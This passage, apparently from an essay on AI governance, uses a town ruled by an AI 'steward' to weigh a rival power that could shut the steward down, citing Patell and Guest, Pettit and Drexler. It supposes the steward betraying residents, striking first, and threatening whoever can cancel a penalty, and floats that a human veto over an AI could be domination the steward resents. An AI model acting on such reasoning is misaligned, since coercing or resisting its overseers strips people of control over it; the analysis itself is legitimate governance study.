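A second power able to punish the steward could solve the town's problem, but its presence could also put the town in danger. Suppose the neighbouring city builds an AI system strong enough to shut the steward down. If the steward is growing faster, the city has a reason to attack while it can still win. The steward can foresee this and may attack first, so a war could start even though neither side wants the other's land.

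Whether the residents should accept that risk depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose a betrayal by the steward would do them 1,000 units of harm, and so would a war. If the chance of betrayal is 2% and the rival would prevent half of all betrayals, the rival prevents 10 units of harm on average. If it also adds a 1.5% chance of war, it causes 15 units on average, so the residents are better off without it. If the chance of betrayal is instead 6%, the rival prevents 30 units on average and is worth having.

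The rival may also act on a false alarm. Clear evidence of a breach makes honest mistakes less likely, but a third party that wanted the city and the steward to fight could try to fake it. Forging a signed order is very hard, but a device that relies on radar or ground vibrations may be easier to fool, as Patell and Guest note when they discuss penalties that trigger automatically.

Letting someone cancel the penalty reduces that danger but creates another. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest see a dilemma in such a vote, because it could prevent a disastrous response to a false alarm but might also give a dominant country a way to escape the penalty. The steward could similarly threaten whoever had the authority to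 call off the city's response.

Like the dishonest official who signs chip licences, the city could also use its threat to extort something, perhaps the town's water. Patell and Guest worry that rivals could press the United States into commitments that go well beyond respecting their sovereignty. The residents might then have to bargain with two powers they can't control.

Pettit's standard applies to the enforcer too. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that a human veto usable at any time and for any reason is arbitrary power over the AI system. If the AI system were a being that non-domination protects, this would be an objection to the veto. Humans who doubt that AI systems have an interest in non-domination may not mind, but the steward might, particularly if it had kept all its promises.

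Some of these dangers are smaller if the rival can defend but not conquer. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest point out that such a weapon has to recognise an attack correctly while both sides try to deceive it. A lock that stops a machine from working outside a fixed boundary is simpler, because it only has to detect the machine's location.

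The city could build machines that are locked to work only within the town's limits. They could block the trucks from reaching the houses but couldn't attack the steward's data centres. The steward would have less reason to fear them, provided the city had few other weapons. It would also want proof that nobody had removed the locks and that the city wasn't building other machines without them, so it would ask the city to provide attestations and logs too.
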